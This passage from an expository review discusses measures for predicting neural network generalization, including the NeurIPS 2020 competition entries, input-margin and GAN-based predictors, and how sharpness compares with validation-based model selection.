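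Weight norms mean different things in networks of different sizes, and comparing networks of a single architecture avoids this problem. But a measure can then score well by tracking one influential training choice, as sharpness may do with the learning rate. Pooling several architectures reduces this risk, but a measure can then score well mainly by distinguishing the architectures, as Cheng and colleagues' function norm partly does.

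Held-out data particularly help measures that use the gradient covariance C. For an interpolating network, C is nearly zero on the training data, but on new data it reflects the network's mistakes. Those mistakes also make up the generalization gap, so predicting the gap from held-out data doesn't show that the training set contains enough information to predict it.

### The 2020 competition

A public competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, allowed no held-out data. Under the rules in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020), entrants submitted code that took a trained image classifier and its training data and returned one number, which should be higher for a larger gap in error. According to Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023), in *Input margins can predict generalization too*, the competition used 550 networks, divided into eight tasks. Four were for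 development and four decided the result. The networks all had a training loss near zero, so ranking them by gap was nearly the same as ranking them by test accuracy.

The only score that counted was conditional mutual information, scaled from 0 to 100. Jiang and colleagues' earlier comparison used it to test for common causes. In both cases, the score does not depend on the direction of the ranking.

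Natekar and Sharma (2020), in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, describe the winning entry, which multiplies two numbers. The first is the Davies–Bouldin index, which measures how tightly a network's internal signals cluster by class. For two classes it is

(s₁ + s₂) / m

where s₁ and s₂ are the typical distances of each class's examples from the centre of that class, and m is the distance between the two centres. If both spreads are 1 and the centres are 4 apart, the index is 0.5. If both spreads double, it rises to 1. The second number comes from blending pairs of training images from the same class and counting how often the network gives the blend a different class.

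This product averaged 22.9 on the four final tasks. Another of the team's entries, based on how far blended images lie from the boundary between two classes, averaged 13.9. On the two development tasks that only the organizers could score in full, the distance measure scored higher, with 38.9 against 23.9 for the product. *Using noise resilience for ranking generalization of deep neural networks* (2020), by another entrant, also reports that different measures worked on different tasks.

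None of the top three methods used the Hessian or gradient covariance. The second-placed team tested how well networks coped with altered training images, and the third measured how a late layer responded to blends. This is not strong evidence against sharpness. Natekar and Sharma report a sharpness baseline only for the two practice tasks. It scored 1.77 on CIFAR-10, compared with zero for the winning product, and 15.85 on SVHN, compared with 32.05.

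Mouton and colleagues later obtained competitive scores with a different distance, measured from a training image to the boundary between classes along only the three to eight directions in which the training images varied most. This distance predicted generalization much better than the shortest distance in any direction, which did not predict it on most tasks, perhaps because the nearest boundary often lies in a direction in which real images never vary.

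Synthetic test images worked better still on several tasks. In *On Predicting Generalization using GANs*, Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) trained an image generator on the classifiers' training set and used each classifier's accuracy on the generated images to predict its test accuracy. Across CIFAR-10 classifiers of many architectures, Kendall's τ between the two accuracies was 0.851. The gap between training and synthetic accuracy outscored the top three teams' methods on four of the six competition tasks they tried. They skipped the competition's other two tasks because the small, uneven datasets made the generator hard to train.

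### Why not use the validation loss?

Anyone with labelled held-out data can estimate the gap directly by subtracting the training loss from the validation loss. They then have no clear reason to compute a TIC term, which relies on approximations, on the same data.

A measure could help if it varied less than held-out error from one held-out sample to another, even if it were slightly biased. With 1,000 held-out images and a true error of 10%, the measured error has a standard deviation of about one percentage point, so it is hard to tell apart two networks whose errors differ by half a point. But the TIC term may not vary less, because a few confident mistakes can dominate C. The closest evidence comes from Naganuma and colleagues' search over training settings, but a single search can't show whether the result came from lower variance or luck.

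Measures computed from training data avoid the objection, and the covariate-shift benchmark compares some of them with validation scores. In this selection test, the information criteria did worse than plain sharpness. The scores are averages over 26 groups of networks, and lower is better.

| Rule for choosing a network | Average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness times distance from starting weights | 0.132 | 0.084 to 0.188 |
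| Sharpness, one step size | 0.144 | 0.097 to 0.196 |
| Highest validation accuracy | 0.178 | 0.111 to 0.255 |
| Random choice | 0.394 | 0.360 to 0.426 |
| Lowest validation loss | 0.435 | 0.302 to 0.573 |

Sharpness did at least as well as validation accuracy here, although the intervals overlap considerably. Validation loss did no better than a random choice, so beating it may not mean much. Naganuma and colleagues' search used validation loss as its baseline, and validation accuracy might have been harder to beat.

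The comparison also leaves out a potential advantage of sharpness. Every network trained on 80% of the available images because the rest formed the validation set, whereas someone who chose by sharpness could have trained on all of them. But the comparison also puts validation scores at a disadvantage compared with ordinary use, because the validation images were clean while the target was the gap on altered ones.

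Some measures need new inputs but no labels, which can save a lot of work where labelling requires an expert. Johnson and Zhang tested one such measure, inconsistency, and it usually predicted the generalization gap better than even sharpness computed on labelled held-out data. The Fisher matrix F needs no real labels either, but the gradient covariance C does, so avoiding labelling cannot be a reason to compute the full TIC term on held-out data.

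Dziugaite and colleagues call a validation score "essentially silent" as a theory because it depends on every detail of the learned weights and the data. Mouton and colleagues similarly criticize synthetic test images for predicting accuracy without linking it to any property of the network. But a measure with curvature or noise in its formula doesn't necessarily explain generalization either. Dziugaite and colleagues' worst-case scores test whether a measure correctly predicts what happens when one training choice changes, and none of their 24 measures did so in every case.
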